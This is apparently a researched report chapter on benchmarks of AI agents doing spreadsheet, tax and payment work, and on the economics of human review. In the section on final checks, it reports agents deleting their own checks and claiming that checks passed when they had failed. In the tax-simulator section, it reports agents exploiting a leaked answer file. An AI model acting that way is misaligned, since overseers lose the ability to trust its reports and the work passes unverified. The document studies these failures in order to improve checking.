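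The whole-task score is strict, and the designers acknowledge that it may reject some solutions that are equivalent to the official one.

### Scores for newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score in March, at 34.89%. The official *SpreadsheetBench* leaderboard (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) listed only the original eight models as of June 2026. In July, the AI developer Kimi (2026) reported 34.8% for its own Kimi K3, 34.7% for Claude Fable 5, 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

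Judged by these scores, the best agents seem to have barely improved, but the comparison is rough because Kimi ran the models in Claude Code and Codex instead of the benchmark's own harness. With 321 tasks, the margin of error is also about five points either way. Some weaker models clearly did improve. GLM-5 scored 17.14% in March, and GLM-5.2 scored 28.1% in July. If the strict scoring rejects some sound answers, it would also limit the top scores, although nobody has measured by how much.

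Kimi gives only overall scores, which don't show whether newer models can repair more than 12% of the faulty workbooks. The scores also predate the models released since July.

### Visible errors can be the hardest to repair

*SpreadsheetBench 2* inserted ten types of error into its debugging workbooks. The table shows the share of target cells that two of the models got right for each type.

| Inserted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
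|---|---|---|
| Plus and minus signs reversed | 86.6% | 20.3% |
| Lookup formula searches the wrong range | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| Reference shifts wrongly when copied | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| Inconsistent colour coding | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| Mixed units, such as thousands and millions | 45.0% | 31.9% |
| Broken or wrong link between sheets | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| Double counting | 40.3% | 56.6% |
| Number typed into a formula | 39.5% | 31.3% |
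| Average taken over the wrong cells | 27.3% | 37.7% |
| Formula shows an error code | 18.4% | 22.3% |

Both AI models did badly on formulas that show an error code, even though these are the easiest errors to notice. In a #REF! error, the code replaces the address of the missing cell, so the agent has to use the rest of the workbook to work out what the formula referred to. The error also spreads to every formula that depends on the broken one. In one sample task, a financial model of a buyout of the software company Amdocs, #REF! fills most of the table of investment returns. An agent that repairs the wrong formula may leave the whole table broken.

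The differences between the two models are less certain because the 100 debugging tasks cover ten error types, so each score probably depends on only a few workbooks.

### Looking in the wrong place

Claude Opus 4.6 failed mainly because it inspected too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells. The designers found this by reading a sample of its failed runs, drawing up six categories of failure, and then using Claude Code to sort the failed runs into them.

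MiniMax M2.5 took more steps than Claude but did worse. In debugging tasks, both models spent over 60% of their steps inspecting the workbook, and MiniMax's share was larger, so the amount of inspection can't explain why Claude repaired three times as many cells.

In the bank model mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote textbook formulas that didn't match the workbook's layout, and only 3 of the 73 target cells were right. The agent also broke a correct part of the workbook by filling cells that had to be empty for other formulas to work. One formula that should have returned 0.0236 then showed #VALUE!.

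Copying a nearby formula can also cause errors. In a model of Procter & Gamble, the same agent had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio. It copied the numerator of a neighbouring ratio, which added short-term and long-term borrowing. The official answer used only long-term borrowing, so the agent's ratio for one period was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. Many analysts count short-term borrowing as debt, so its formula would be reasonable in another workbook, but the agent needed to check which definition this one used.

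Newer agents also miss evidence in workbooks. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 models and settings in September on 70 questions that professionals wrote about a workbook or data file. The agents only had to answer the questions, not edit the files. Gemini 4 Argon met every requirement in 38.3% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 30.3%, while the median was 19.3%. The professionals based the questions on work at which AI had already failed them, so ordinary questions would be easier.

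In one task, Muse Spark 1.3 had to list all tenancies with a rent discount about to end or a break clause that the tenant could still use. It listed six of the nine. The other three qualified only through break clauses, which were on a separate sheet, and a filter hid one of them. All six entries were correct, so a reader who checked each one would have found nothing wrong.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products as equally ready and said the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. Another sheet listed who was handling it and showed that only one of the products was cleared. Falsely saying that information is missing is particularly harmful because it discourages the reader from looking for it.

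### Finding an error and leaving it in place

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes found an error but failed to repair it. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, it found all three double-counting errors in a workbook for valuing the car-repair chain Monro. In one of them, the current and long-term lease debts took their figures from the same cells, so the balance sheet counted the same debt twice.

The agent corrected the other two errors but left this one because it had grouped the error with calculations that might have been intentional. One total that depended on it came to 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14, about 15% too high. The designers classify this run as a failure to inspect the workbook enough. That label is doubtful, since the agent had found the error but misjudged it. If other runs have similarly doubtful labels, the analysis may overstate how much further inspection would help.

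An agent can also change things that weren't wrong. A workbook for the software company Atlassian used blue for typed-in numbers, black for calculations and green for links to other sheets, and some cells had the wrong colour. The agent understood this, but most of its 13 changes were to formulas. In one cell it changed −0.3 to 0.3 when it only needed to make the text blue. If such a cell held a forecast 30% fall in a cost, the change would turn it into a 30% rise.

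### What happens after an agent meets an error

The designers also measured error recovery. Among tasks in which an agent met at least one error while working, such as a crashed program or a wrong intermediate result, they counted how often the agent fixed at least one error and how often it finished the task correctly. The last column of the table shows each model's result on all tasks of that type for comparison.

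| Model and type of task | Met an error | Fixed at least one | Finished correctly | Finished correctly, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, templates | 100% | 72% | 7% | 7% |
| MiniMax M2.5, financial models | 100% | 47% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, debugging | 100% | 34% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, financial models | 100% | 50% | 45% | 34% |

On financial models, MiniMax fixed an error 47% of the time but finished correctly only 9% of the time, while Claude's rates were 50% and 45%. The designers conclude that when MiniMax fixes the immediate problem, the rest of its work is already too flawed to produce a correct result.

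The last column shows that MiniMax did about as well on tasks where it met an error as on all tasks. It usually failed either way, so the errors don't seem to have caused the failures. Claude did better on the financial models where it met an error, although that could be chance because there were few tasks. An error message during the work is therefore a poor guide to whether the finished workbook will be right.

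MiniMax also ran into errors more often, in 62% to 88% of tasks depending on the type of task, compared with 16% to 67% for Claude.

### When analysts disagree about the right answer

A program can compare a repaired workbook with the original, but a company valuation has no single correct answer. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* measured how much professionals disagree by using one analyst's valuation to grade another's. The median score over 108 comparisons was 0.33, so in a typical comparison the two analysts were close on only a third of the figures. Their discount rates were within half a percentage point of each other in 13% of comparisons, and the typical gap was 1.47 points. A gap of that size would reduce the value of a business that generates $10 million a year forever from $111.1 million at a rate of 9% to $95.5 million at 10.47%.

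The researchers therefore built a benchmark called GAUGE, which uses 1,001 valuation workbooks by practising analysts as its standard for what is reasonable. Each task gives an agent three years of a company's accounts and asks for a complete financial model. Code checks the requirements that have a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. An AI model grades quality, such as whether the sales forecast follows from what drives the business.

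GAUGE accepts a range of discount rates. If an analyst used a 9% rate to value a company, the range extends 3.74 percentage points either way, from 5.26% to 12.74%. If most analysts in that industry use between 7.5% and 11%, the range narrows to those figures.

Such wide ranges catch only large mistakes. To test the industry ranges, the researchers shifted analysts' genuine figures by twice the usual disagreement. The ranges rejected 66% of the shifted figures, but also 19% of the genuine ones.

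Serious structural faults limit a workbook's score however good the rest of the work is. One workbook, for the telecoms company Verizon, met 96% of its requirements but didn't balance in any of the five forecast years, so it scored 40 out of 100. The agent had built a sheet of checks that would have shown FAIL for all five years, but it never ran them.

In July 2026, the researchers tested 24 agents on 48 companies each. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the agents at 53.4, far below the senior analysts' 88.3. Junior analysts averaged 66.0 and finance students 43.2 when unfinished attempts were counted as zero, as they were for the agents.

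Every agent did better on mechanics than on judgement, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. Agents defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of the runs where it applied, but distinguished spending to maintain the business from spending to expand it in only 2%. An analyst needs that distinction to judge how much cash the company could pay out if it stopped growing.

### "All final checks passed!"

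Across the 1,152 runs, the agents made 23,186 tool calls, at least 8.7% of which returned an error. Agents that encountered more errors didn't rank significantly lower, although a test with only 24 agents could have missed a modest relationship. Python failures were visible in 547 runs, but 539 of those still produced a workbook.

An agent can fix the errors that stop its program from running and still produce a faulty workbook. When Step 3.7 Flash was modelling the retailer TJX, its program failed twice because it hadn't loaded a feature for setting fonts. The agent corrected the problem each time, and its own checking program later printed "All final checks passed!" But the workbook contained 14 Excel errors and failed 13 of the 22 essential automatic checks.

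The agent could miss these errors because the Python library it used writes formulas into a workbook without calculating them. An error code such as #VALUE! appears only when Excel or a similar program calculates the file. The records show no sign that Step 3.7 Flash used such a program to calculate its files in any run it completed.

Across all agents, at least 41% of the completed runs included a recalculation. Agents that recalculated in fewer than half of their runs produced balance sheets that didn't balance 32.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the other agents. Agents that recalculate more often may also be better at accounting, so recalculating may not explain the whole difference.

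Claude Sonnet 5 always recalculated its workbooks but still failed the balance-sheet check in 40% of its runs. On General Motors, it found a gap that grew to $60.6 billion by the last forecast year. It ran out of steps while still looking for the cause, and delivered the workbook anyway.

Agents sometimes also weakened or misread their own checks. MiniMax M3 had written a check that stopped its program when the rows of a model for the manufacturer Emerson were inconsistent. It deleted the check and continued, which hid the error. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed three times to confirm that a chart contained the right data, but still reported that the file "confirms all 4 series are present". The chart met 3 of its 23 requirements.

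Two runs in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* show how differently agents can respond to similar error messages. Grok 4.5 got an error when it tried to write to a merged cell, which the library doesn't allow. It identified the merged cells, moved its text and reran all its checks. Its workbook had no serious structural faults. DeepSeek V4 Pro also hit a merged-cell error while scanning its workbook for typed-in numbers that should have been formulas. It changed its program to skip merged cells, then accepted the typed-in numbers that the new scan found. The balance sheet in the workbook it delivered was $285.2 billion out of balance by the last year.

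### Matching the check to the error

These failures call for different checks, and some of them are cheap to automate.

| Error | Example | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A program stops | The missing font feature | The error message |
| A formula shows an error code | TJX | Recalculate the finished workbook and search every sheet for error codes |
| The statements don't agree | General Motors | Recalculate, then compare the totals |
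| An unwanted change | −0.3 changed to 0.3 | Compare every cell with the original workbook |
| A cost counted twice | Delivery charges | Compare the total with the ledger or another independent source |
| A missing item | The three tenancies | List every sheet, comment, filter and image, then search each for items that qualify |
| An unsuitable assumption or definition | The discount rate | Ask an experienced analyst, who can compare it with similar companies |

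The harness should recalculate the workbook and compare it with the original, because agents can skip these checks or misreport the results. It could also reject any workbook that contains error codes. An agent might respond by replacing a broken formula with a typed-in number, so the comparison should cover formulas as well as values.

Listing a workbook's contents is also easy to automate. Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python can find every sheet, comment, filter and embedded image. The agent still has to recognise which of them matter.

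None of these automatic checks would catch the error with the delivery charges in the opening example, because the workbook shows no error codes and its formulas calculate correctly. If the company's ledger covers the same period, it will show total costs of $320,000, compared with $350,000 in the workbook. The $30,000 difference matches the delivery line, which makes the cause easy to find.

A forecast can't be checked against a ledger yet, but an analyst could notice that its costs are 87.5% of sales, up from 80% in past years. The increase might come from counting a cost twice, or the company might expect higher fuel prices. Someone who knows the business has to decide which explanation is right.

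## What errors cost in tax checks and payments

A company can't check everything with equal care, so it needs to know which errors would do the most harm. A pass rate doesn't help, because it counts small and large failures equally. Errors also affect different people. If an agent overstates a client's tax, the client loses money, and if it flags a correct entry as suspicious, an accountant loses an hour. Some errors are also harder to reverse than others. An accountant can delete a draft bill but may never recover a payment that went to a fraudster.

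### Putting a price on errors

When an agent checks a tax filing, it can miss a defect or report a false finding, meaning a correct item that it flags as wrong. The expected loss is the average cost of these errors over many filings:

expected loss = total fines for missed defects × chance of an audit + number of false findings × cost of investigating each one

In this invented example, two agents each check 100 entries, ten of which are wrong. In an audit, nine of the wrong entries would each bring a $1,000 fine, and the tenth a $200,000 fine. The chance of an audit is 15%, and a false finding costs $100 to investigate.

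| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Small defects missed | 0 | 4 |
| Large defects missed | 1 | 0 |
| False findings | 0 | 6 |
| Entries judged correctly | 99 | 90 |
| Expected fines | $30,000 | $600 |
| Cost of investigating false findings | $0 | $600 |
| Expected loss | $30,000 | $1,200 |

Agent A makes one mistake and Agent B makes ten, but A's expected loss is 25 times as large. A would cost less only if the chance of an audit were below about 0.3%. The expected loss is also an average. With Agent A, the company will pay either $200,000 or nothing, and a small company might not survive the fine.

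### More correct answers, larger losses

The same reversal has occurred with real models. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 short invented cases, given along with the relevant sections of US tax law. It priced the answers as if the company offering the service had promised to cover its clients' losses. Overstating the tax cost the whole overpayment. Understating it by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the amount owed cost a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, while smaller understatements cost nothing. Declining to answer cost $270, the average amount an American spends on filing a return.

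| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average loss per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| o3, answering directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, writing a program to calculate the tax | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| DeepSeek-R1, answering directly | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| DeepSeek-R1, answering only if two attempts agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 |

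When answering directly, o3 got eight more cases right than GPT-4.1 but lost 12 times as much money. Its wrong answers cost about $14,600 each on average, compared with about $1,000 for GPT-4.1. Paying a person $270 per case would have been cheaper than using either model.

DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer correct answers when it had to reach the same result twice, but its average loss fell by about two-thirds because it also gave fewer wrong ones. The margins of error on the two average losses overlap, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

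Writing a program helped o3 but not every model. Llama 3.3 70B got only one case right this way, and its average loss was about $252,000.

The formula's prices for errors are debatable. It counts a $1,000 overpayment as a $1,000 cost but a $4,000 underpayment as no cost, although the taxpayer may later owe the $4,000 with interest. The models are also from 2025, so the results are more useful for showing how prices can change a ranking than for judging current agents.

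### Checking simulated Brazilian tax filings

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) applies this approach to accounting agents. Its simulator produces a year of records for an invented Brazilian company, including invoices, ledger entries and legally required filings, then inserts errors for an agent to find. The paper appeared on 25 November 2026 and was corrected five days later.

Most of the prices come from a Brazilian law on faulty filings. Errors in how a company presents its records cost 0.5% of its annual revenue. A wrong transaction typically costs 5% of its value, up to 1% of revenue. Errors of substance, such as claiming a tax credit for goods that don't qualify, cost 1.75 times the amount involved, multiplied by the chance of an audit. Nobody knows that chance, so the authors tried 5%, 15% and 40%. They set the cost of a false finding at 250 reais and also tried 1,500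 reais.

In their first study, each of 30 companies had one error that fixed checks could find and one that required judgement. These were the results with a 15% chance of an audit:

| Method | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| Report every type of error without looking | R$28,110 |
| Report nothing | R$24,360 |
| DeepSeek agent | R$13,955 |
| Gemini agent | R$12,331 |
| Rules engine | R$9,140 |
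| Rules engine and Gemini agent combined | R$5,073 |

The rules engine is ordinary software that runs a fixed list of checks. It had no rules for the errors that required judgement, so it missed all of them, but it caught the other error at 28 of the 30 companies. The Gemini agent found 58% of each kind. Both agents could run the rules engine as one of their tools, yet in about 40% of their runs they used all 60 tool calls without reporting anything. The gap between the Gemini agent and the rules engine could be due to chance, but the DeepSeek agent was clearly worse. The combined figure comes from merging the two sets of findings afterwards.

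The agents may have done even worse without a flaw in the simulator, which let them open a file that revealed which types of error the company's records contained. They had opened it in most of the runs that the authors later examined. In a later test with a GLM model on other companies, the average loss was R$23,987 with the file available and R$35,155 without it.

### Reading scanned documents

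In their next study, Theodoro and Theodoro added scanned receipts, invoices and delivery slips. Some errors were visible only in the scans, such as a sale recorded in December when the delivery stamp shows January. The simulator also tilted and degraded some scans, which made text-recognition software misread them.

This time the rules engine ran automatically before the agent started, and an agent that could see the scans had an average loss of about R$6,000, compared with R$15,719 for the rules engine alone. But adding text recognition and four new rules cut the rules engine's average loss to R$108 on clean scans, R$1,858 on slightly degraded ones and R$4,937 on badly degraded ones. The agent's average loss was higher at all three levels of scan quality, although the difference on the worst scans could be due to chance.

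An agent could also have guessed that something was wrong without reading the scans, because companies with more errors in their scans had more scans. In their latest study, the authors gave each of 60 new companies exactly 20 scans. The agent that saw the images then did no better than the same model reading the recognised text, so the authors withdrew their earlier claim that seeing the images helped.

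The table gives the results on badly degraded scans.

| Method | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| Original rules engine, then an agent that sees the scans | R$7,458 |
| Improved rules with ordinary text recognition | R$4,514 |
| Improved rules with ordinary text recognition, then the agent | R$3,835 |
| Improved rules after a language model transcribes each page | R$682 |

The cheapest method used a language model only to transcribe the pages. The rules then found 121 of the 123 errors, the same number as on clean scans.

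Adding the agent after the improved rules reduced the average loss, but losses rose at 45 companies and fell at only nine. The agent found nine more errors and reported 123 false findings. Each additional error it found saved about R$7,900, so the agent was worth using only if a false finding cost less than R$581 to investigate. It was told that a rejected finding cost nothing, which may have encouraged it to report too many findings.

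In one test, an agent clearly beat the improved rules. Researchers reworded the evidence for some errors at 30 companies so that it no longer matched the rules' keywords or patterns, and the agent's average loss was R$7,514 lower than the rules'. Its whole lead came from 15 late deliveries whose stamps gave the month as a word instead of a number. The agent found all 15, while the rules missed them all because they couldn't read the dates. A programmer could probably have removed this lead by adding a date format to the rules. Where the rewording changed more than a date format, the agent found only 20 of 45 errors.

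Theodoro and Theodoro now conclude that their evidence doesn't settle whether agents can beat well-built rules. The simulator favours the rules because the program that inserts the errors uses the same keywords that the rules use to detect them. The last two studies used inexpensive models, and no accountant attempted the task for comparison. A check on the simulator also failed for two of the 123 errors, so the authors treat all the latest results as exploratory, as the plan they set in advance required.

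### Complete tax returns

Ordinary software is well suited to calculating tax returns. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) consists of US returns that Column Tax uses to test its tax software, so a model that scores 100% only matches that software. A return passes only if every checked line is correct. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year.

| Model | Calculates the return itself | Calculates it with web search | Best result from a program the model wrote |
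|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

Without web search, GPT-6 got 83% of the individual lines right but only 38% of the returns. A return counts as wrong if any line is wrong, and some lines depend on a chain of up to 30 calculations.

For the last column, the model translated each line of the tax forms into a small function. The researchers ran the resulting program on sample returns, and the model rewrote functions that gave wrong results. The finished program then calculated the test returns without the model.

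The columns aren't exactly comparable. The benchmark has 51 returns, but the percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the models' own calculations and 40 for the programs. A program with a perfect score could also still contain errors, because these returns test only about 73% of the alternative paths through the rules. When the researchers compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions, seven gave different results for some inputs. Six of the differences were the model's mistakes, and the seventh was a mistake in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. An error like this would affect every return with the same circumstances, but correcting one function would fix them all.

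TaxCalcBench supplies all the facts, whereas a real client often forgets to mention something. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, withholds some facts, so the agent has to ask a simulated taxpayer for them. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of its returns for the 2025 tax year, the best result as of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right most often, 81.8% of the time. Opus 5.5's errors were concentrated in a few areas. Its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average, so a reviewer could start there.

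Agents also do better at calculation than at other parts of corporate tax work. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which has 193 research questions, the best score in September was 88% for calculations, 73% for forms and filings, and 71% for disputes and precedents. The agents had a calculator and could look up the law. Claude Fable 5.1 led overall with 77.64%, but that score includes partial credit, and only 49.22% of its answers were completely right.

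### Preparing a payment without sending it

Taxpayers can often correct a return after filing it, but a company may be unable to reverse a payment. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) tests how agents handle this risk at a simulated construction company that uses 35 applications, including accounting software, bank portals and email. The benchmark has 1,014 task descriptions, but the main results from June 2026 cover only the 40 that were ready to run at the time.

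In one task, the agent has to find a $14,350 invoice, match it to an existing contract, create a draft bill and draft an email asking a manager for approval. A program compares the applications before and after the run to check that the agent made all the required changes and none of the forbidden ones. This catches an agent that does the work correctly but also changes something it should have left alone.

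In 26 of the 40 tasks, the agent could overstep by sending a payment, releasing payroll or filing a form with the government. It passes only if it prepares the work and leaves that step to a person, so an agent that tries to send a payment fails even if the amount and supplier are right. A reviewer can correct a wrong bank account in a draft in a minute, but once the payment goes out, the company may not get the money back. Stopping at a draft also preserves the usual company control that one person prepares a payment and another approves it.

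| Model | Tasks passed on a single attempt | Tasks passed on all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 30% |

The ranking of the three models is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. The fall in DeepSeek-V3.1's score over five attempts is more informative, because it compares the same model on the same tasks. All three are older models whose weights anyone can download, and Srivastava hadn't yet tested the leading commercial ones.

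All three models passed every attempt at checking payroll reports, but DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 30% of its attempts at copying approved invoices from the project software to the accounting system, and the Qwen models passed none. Blocking payments to a supplier whose insurance has expired takes a person less than five minutes, but DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in only 36% of attempts and the Qwen models in none.

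No model carried out a forbidden payment, but this is little evidence of how careful the models are, because their instructions prohibited moving money and the simulated payment tools can't send any. The scores also don't reflect how much harm a failure would do. Missing an expired insurance policy counts as one failed task, and so does failing to copy an invoice, though the first could leave the company liable for an accident and the second might only delay a payment.

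### When to use ordinary software

Ordinary software is the better choice when a company can write down the rule and the data arrives in a fixed format, as with calculating tax, comparing totals and looking for missing invoice numbers. The software gives the same answer each time it gets the same data, and a programmer can trace a wrong answer to a particular rule.

An agent is more useful when data is missing or the rules don't cover a case. Suppose a company wants to check that it recorded its December sales in the right month. A language model can read the date on each delivery slip, even if it is written as "5 Jan" instead of "05/01", and ordinary software can compare that date with the ledger. If a slip is unreadable or two documents disagree, an agent can gather the contract and emails so that an accountant can decide. A model can also write new rules, as GPT-6 did for the tax forms,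 but the company should test them on past cases before using them.

A company can test an agent on last year's filings before using it to search for errors that the company's software misses. Suppose the agent finds two more errors, each with an expected cost of $5,000, and reports 50 false findings. The company gains $5,000 if each false finding costs $100 of an accountant's time, but loses $2,500 if each costs $250.

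## Human review and responsibility

A company that uses an agent for its accounts will usually have a person check the work before anyone relies on it. The accuracy of the accounts then depends on how many of the agent's errors that person finds, and the time saved depends on how long the check takes.

### A field study of accountants using AI

In a 2026 study in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Choi, of Stanford, and Xie, of MIT, examined how accountants use AI at work by surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, the software could sort transactions, summarise contracts and look for anomalies. It assisted accountants and didn't close the books by itself, so the study concerns a simpler kind of delegation than most of the benchmarks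 do.

The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper at length. The accountants described three consecutive working weeks. The Journal of Accountancy reports that those who used AI had 21% more billable hours. The table gives this result and the working paper's other main results.

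| Measure | Difference for accountants using AI |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Billable hours | 21% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less |
| Time to close a month's books | 7.5 days less |
| Number of accounts used to sort transactions | 12% more |

The 55% figure may mean that accountants using AI worked for the same clients more often, since CFO Brew (2025) notes that the number of different clients didn't differ significantly overall. The 7.5-day reduction in the time to close a month is large, at about a third of the 21.6 days accountants took on average.

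The 12% increase is the study's evidence of better quality. More accounts make the books more detailed, but they don't show that each transaction is in the right account. For example, moving a company's hosting costs from a general account to a new one for office software would make its books more detailed but its gross margin wrong.

These comparisons also don't show that AI caused the differences. Choi and Xie acknowledged in their 2024 registration of *Human + AI in Accounting* that the firms in their data had chosen to use AI. Such firms may already have been better organised. To address this, they planned an experiment that would assign 50 accountants to work with AI and 50 without it. In a pilot, the accountants with AI sorted transactions faster and more accurately. The pilot is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but sorting transactions is among the easier accounting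 tasks.

AI helps with some office tasks but not others. In a field experiment reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), public-sector staff using AI did 17% better work on a document task and finished it 34% faster. On a data task, their work was 12% worse and they were no faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

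### Experience and confidence scores

The software gave each suggestion a confidence score, and Choi and Xie found that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that junior staff were more likely to accept a suggestion even when the software had marked it as uncertain. Others ignored useful suggestions, according to CFO Dive, and both habits reduced the benefit of the software.

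Experienced accountants also used the AI more than their colleagues did for sorting transactions and less for accruals. That division is sensible, since schedules and accruals had the lowest scores in APEX-Accounting.

But Choi and Xie also found that accountants in general tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions, so a low confidence score doesn't guarantee a careful review. The scores also don't flag errors the software makes with high confidence, such as recording a hosting bill under office software every month for a year.

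### What finance executives report

In May 2026, Workiva, which sells corporate reporting software, surveyed 2,272 people who work in finance, risk and sustainability, including 847 senior executives. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 84% of the executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, but 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or outside audiences.

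In a survey about AI output in annual reports, 84% of executives were confident that it was accurate, as were 76% of the staff who do the work, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* divides the 84% into 45% who were very confident and 39% who were only somewhat confident. A Wakefield Research survey set a higher standard, and only 14% of chief financial officers completely trusted AI to produce accurate accounting data on its own, according to CFO Dive's *‘Massive trust gap’ hinders CFOs’ AI ambitions, study finds* (2026).

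The 26% is the share of executives who reported such errors, so it isn't an error rate. An executive whose company published one wrong figure counts the same as one whose company published a hundred, and a company that never audits its use of AI can't report any errors. At least one news report also got the result backwards. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that the audits had caught the mistakes before they reached the board or outsiders, which would suggest that review was working.

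Finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI output, according to *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026) from Sage, which sells accounting software. The research company IDC ran the survey for Sage in February 2026, with 2,275 senior finance staff at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In the United States, 19% reported spending 30 hours or more. That would leave a senior manager little time for anything else, so some respondents may have counted their whole team's hours.

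Thirteen hours of checking could still be worthwhile if the AI saves 30. A report from the software company Workday compares the time AI saves with the time spent fixing its output, although it covers employees in general and not only accountants. According to Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review*, correcting and rewriting poor output used up about 37% of the time saved. At that rate, an employee who saves ten hours keeps a little over six.

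All three companies sell software and benefit if customers worry about unreliable AI. Self-reports would be limited even with a different sponsor, because people can't report errors they missed. Someone who accepts every answer will report a large time saving and no problems.

### When delegation saves time

Delegating a task saves staff time if

review time + chance of rework × rework time < time to do the job by hand

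Suppose an accountant takes 60 minutes to do a reconciliation by hand and 20 minutes to review an agent's version. If the agent's version isn't good enough, the accountant starts again and spends another 60 minutes. With a 30% chance of rework, the expected time is 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes, which is 22 minutes less than doing it by hand. With a 70% chance, it is 62 minutes, which is slower than doing it by hand. The two methods take equally long when the chance of rework is two-thirds. Patwardhan and colleagues used this calculation for GDPval, but also counted the few minutes the model takes.

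Review time often matters more than the agent's accuracy. Reviewing a reconciliation that doesn't show where its figures came from might take 45 minutes. If 30% of these reconciliations then have to be redone, at 60 minutes each, the expected time is 63 minutes per reconciliation. A clear reconciliation is also quicker to repair. If review takes about 20 minutes and the accountant can fix a faulty reconciliation in 15 minutes instead of starting again, the expected time is about 31 minutes, even when 70% need fixing.

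### When the reviewer misses errors

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer finds every faulty reconciliation. Suppose 30 out of 100 are faulty and the reviewer finds only 15. The company then redoes 15 reconciliations instead of 30, so delegation seems to save more time, but the company will have to correct the other 15 later. The table assumes that each missed error takes five hours to trace and correct.

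| Average minutes per reconciliation | Reviewer finds every error | Reviewer finds half | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Redoing faulty work | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Correcting missed errors later | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 38 | 74 | 90 |

A manager who looks only at this month's timesheets will see 38 minutes for the careful reviewer and 29 for the careless one, so the careless reviewer will seem more productive even though their full cost is nearly twice as high.

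A fair comparison must also include the accountant's own mistakes. If an accountant working by hand gets 5% of reconciliations wrong, and those errors also take five hours each to correct, each reconciliation takes 75 minutes on average, including corrections. That is about the same as delegating to an agent with a reviewer who misses half the errors, and almost twice as long as delegating with a careful reviewer.

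*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how long a reviewer should spend looking for errors. In a simple version, each extra minute of checking finds the same fraction of the errors that remain. If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, the chance of still missing it after t minutes is e^(−t/κ). With an error rate p and a cost of C minutes for each missed error, the expected cost is

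t + p × C × e^(−t/κ)

Checking an agent's work saves time on average only if the probability of an error, p, is greater than κ/C, where κ is the average time it takes to find an error and C is the time lost if the error is missed. In that case, the best checking time is κ × ln(pC/κ). For example, if finding an error takes ten minutes on average and missing one loses 500 minutes, checking saves time only when p is above 2%.

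| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Share of work still wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 minutes | 2% |
| 10% | 16 minutes | 2% |
| 4% | 7 minutes | 2% |
| 2% | None | 2% |
| 1% | None | 1% |

As the agent improves, the reviewer therefore spends less time checking its work, so the finished accounts don't become more accurate until the agent is good enough to need no checking.

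In the same model, if a reviewer trusts an agent too much and believes its error rate is 1/m of the true value, the company loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per piece of work. For example, m is 4 if the true rate is 30% and the reviewer believes it is 7.5%. The reviewer then checks for 13 minutes instead of 27, and 8% of the work is still wrong after review instead of 2%. This saves about 14 minutes of checking, but the company loses 30 minutes to the extra missed errors, so the net loss is about 16 minutes.

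The assumption about finding errors is too optimistic for much accounting work. A reviewer could reread the law firm's two zero balances for an hour and still not find the misplaced fees, because the evidence is in another document. *Counting the Bandages* also has no new data on human reviewers, so it is unknown how closely real accountants follow the model.

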